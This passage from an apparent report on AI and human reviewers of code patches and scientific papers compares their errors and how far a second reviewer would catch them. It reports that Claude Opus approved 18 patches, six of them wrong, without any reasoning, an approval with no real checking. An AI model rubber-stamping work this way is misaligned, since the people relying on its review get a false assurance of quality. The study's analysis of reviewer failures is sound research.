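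Opus may also have accepted some wrong patches because they resembled an official fix it remembered. In reviews that model coders flagged because Opus appeared to remember the fix, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. The bugs in the flagged reviews could also have been harder to review. The problem may be specific to tests on old bugs, since a new bug has no published fix to remember.

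Some approvals involved almost no checking. At low effort, Opus produced no reasoning before accepting 18 patches, six of which were wrong. Human reviewers do something similar when they write only "looks good to me", and such approvals made up 18.9% of human comments in the instruction-file study.

### Which errors a second reviewer would correct

A human specialist could correct many of the models' excessive demands and mistakes about norms, as the scientists did when they rated the criticisms. In OpenAI's experiment, contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. But the scientists worked in the papers' subfields, which an ordinary reviewer may not know as well. Human reviewers can also be too demanding. One scientist called two models' criticisms of a paper on bacterial communities too harsh, and noted that a human reviewer had made similar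 ones.

Yang and colleagues looked at 139 pull requests that contained AI-written instruction files and had both human and model reviewers. In 109 of them (78%), a person raised a concern that the model had missed. They do not report how often a model raised a concern that the people had missed, so it is unclear which kind of reviewer added more to the other's review.

A model can check code and statistics that human reviewers don't have time to check. It might also make vague human criticisms more precise. The ICLR conference tested this in 2025 with a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, using a model to encourage reviewers to write more specific comments that authors could act on.

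When a reviewer wrongly claims that something is missing, a second reviewer, human or model, should be able to correct the error easily by finding the passage. A person checking the air-quality review would need to find one equation, and a model could search a paper for an answer to a human reviewer's question. This is an inference from the type of error, not a measured result.

Evidence that models can recognise false criticisms is weaker than it looks. Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists called nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, so a judge that approved every criticism would have agreed with them about as often without detecting any false ones.

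Other errors would probably survive a second review because both kinds of reviewer make them. In the paper on bacterial communities, the authors based one claim on their own earlier work. Two models and a human reviewer questioned the claim. The scientist who rated the reviews concluded that the human reviewer and one of the models had not read the cited papers. An editor who saw the same objection from a person and a model might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

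Long supplements may also cause humans and models to miss the same flaws. GPT-5.2 based one criticism on the number 281 in a paper's main text, but a supplementary figure showed that this was a misprint for 69,281. Three of the scientists' comments describe models that missed supplementary material, although the models had access to the files. None of these studies measured how often human reviewers open supplements. Reviewers who lack the time to read submitted code probably skip many supplements too, so both they and a model could miss a flaw that appears only there.

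A second model may not help much either. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of the patches they rejected were the same. There were 21 wrong patches that both models accepted, compared with about 13 if their mistakes had been independent.
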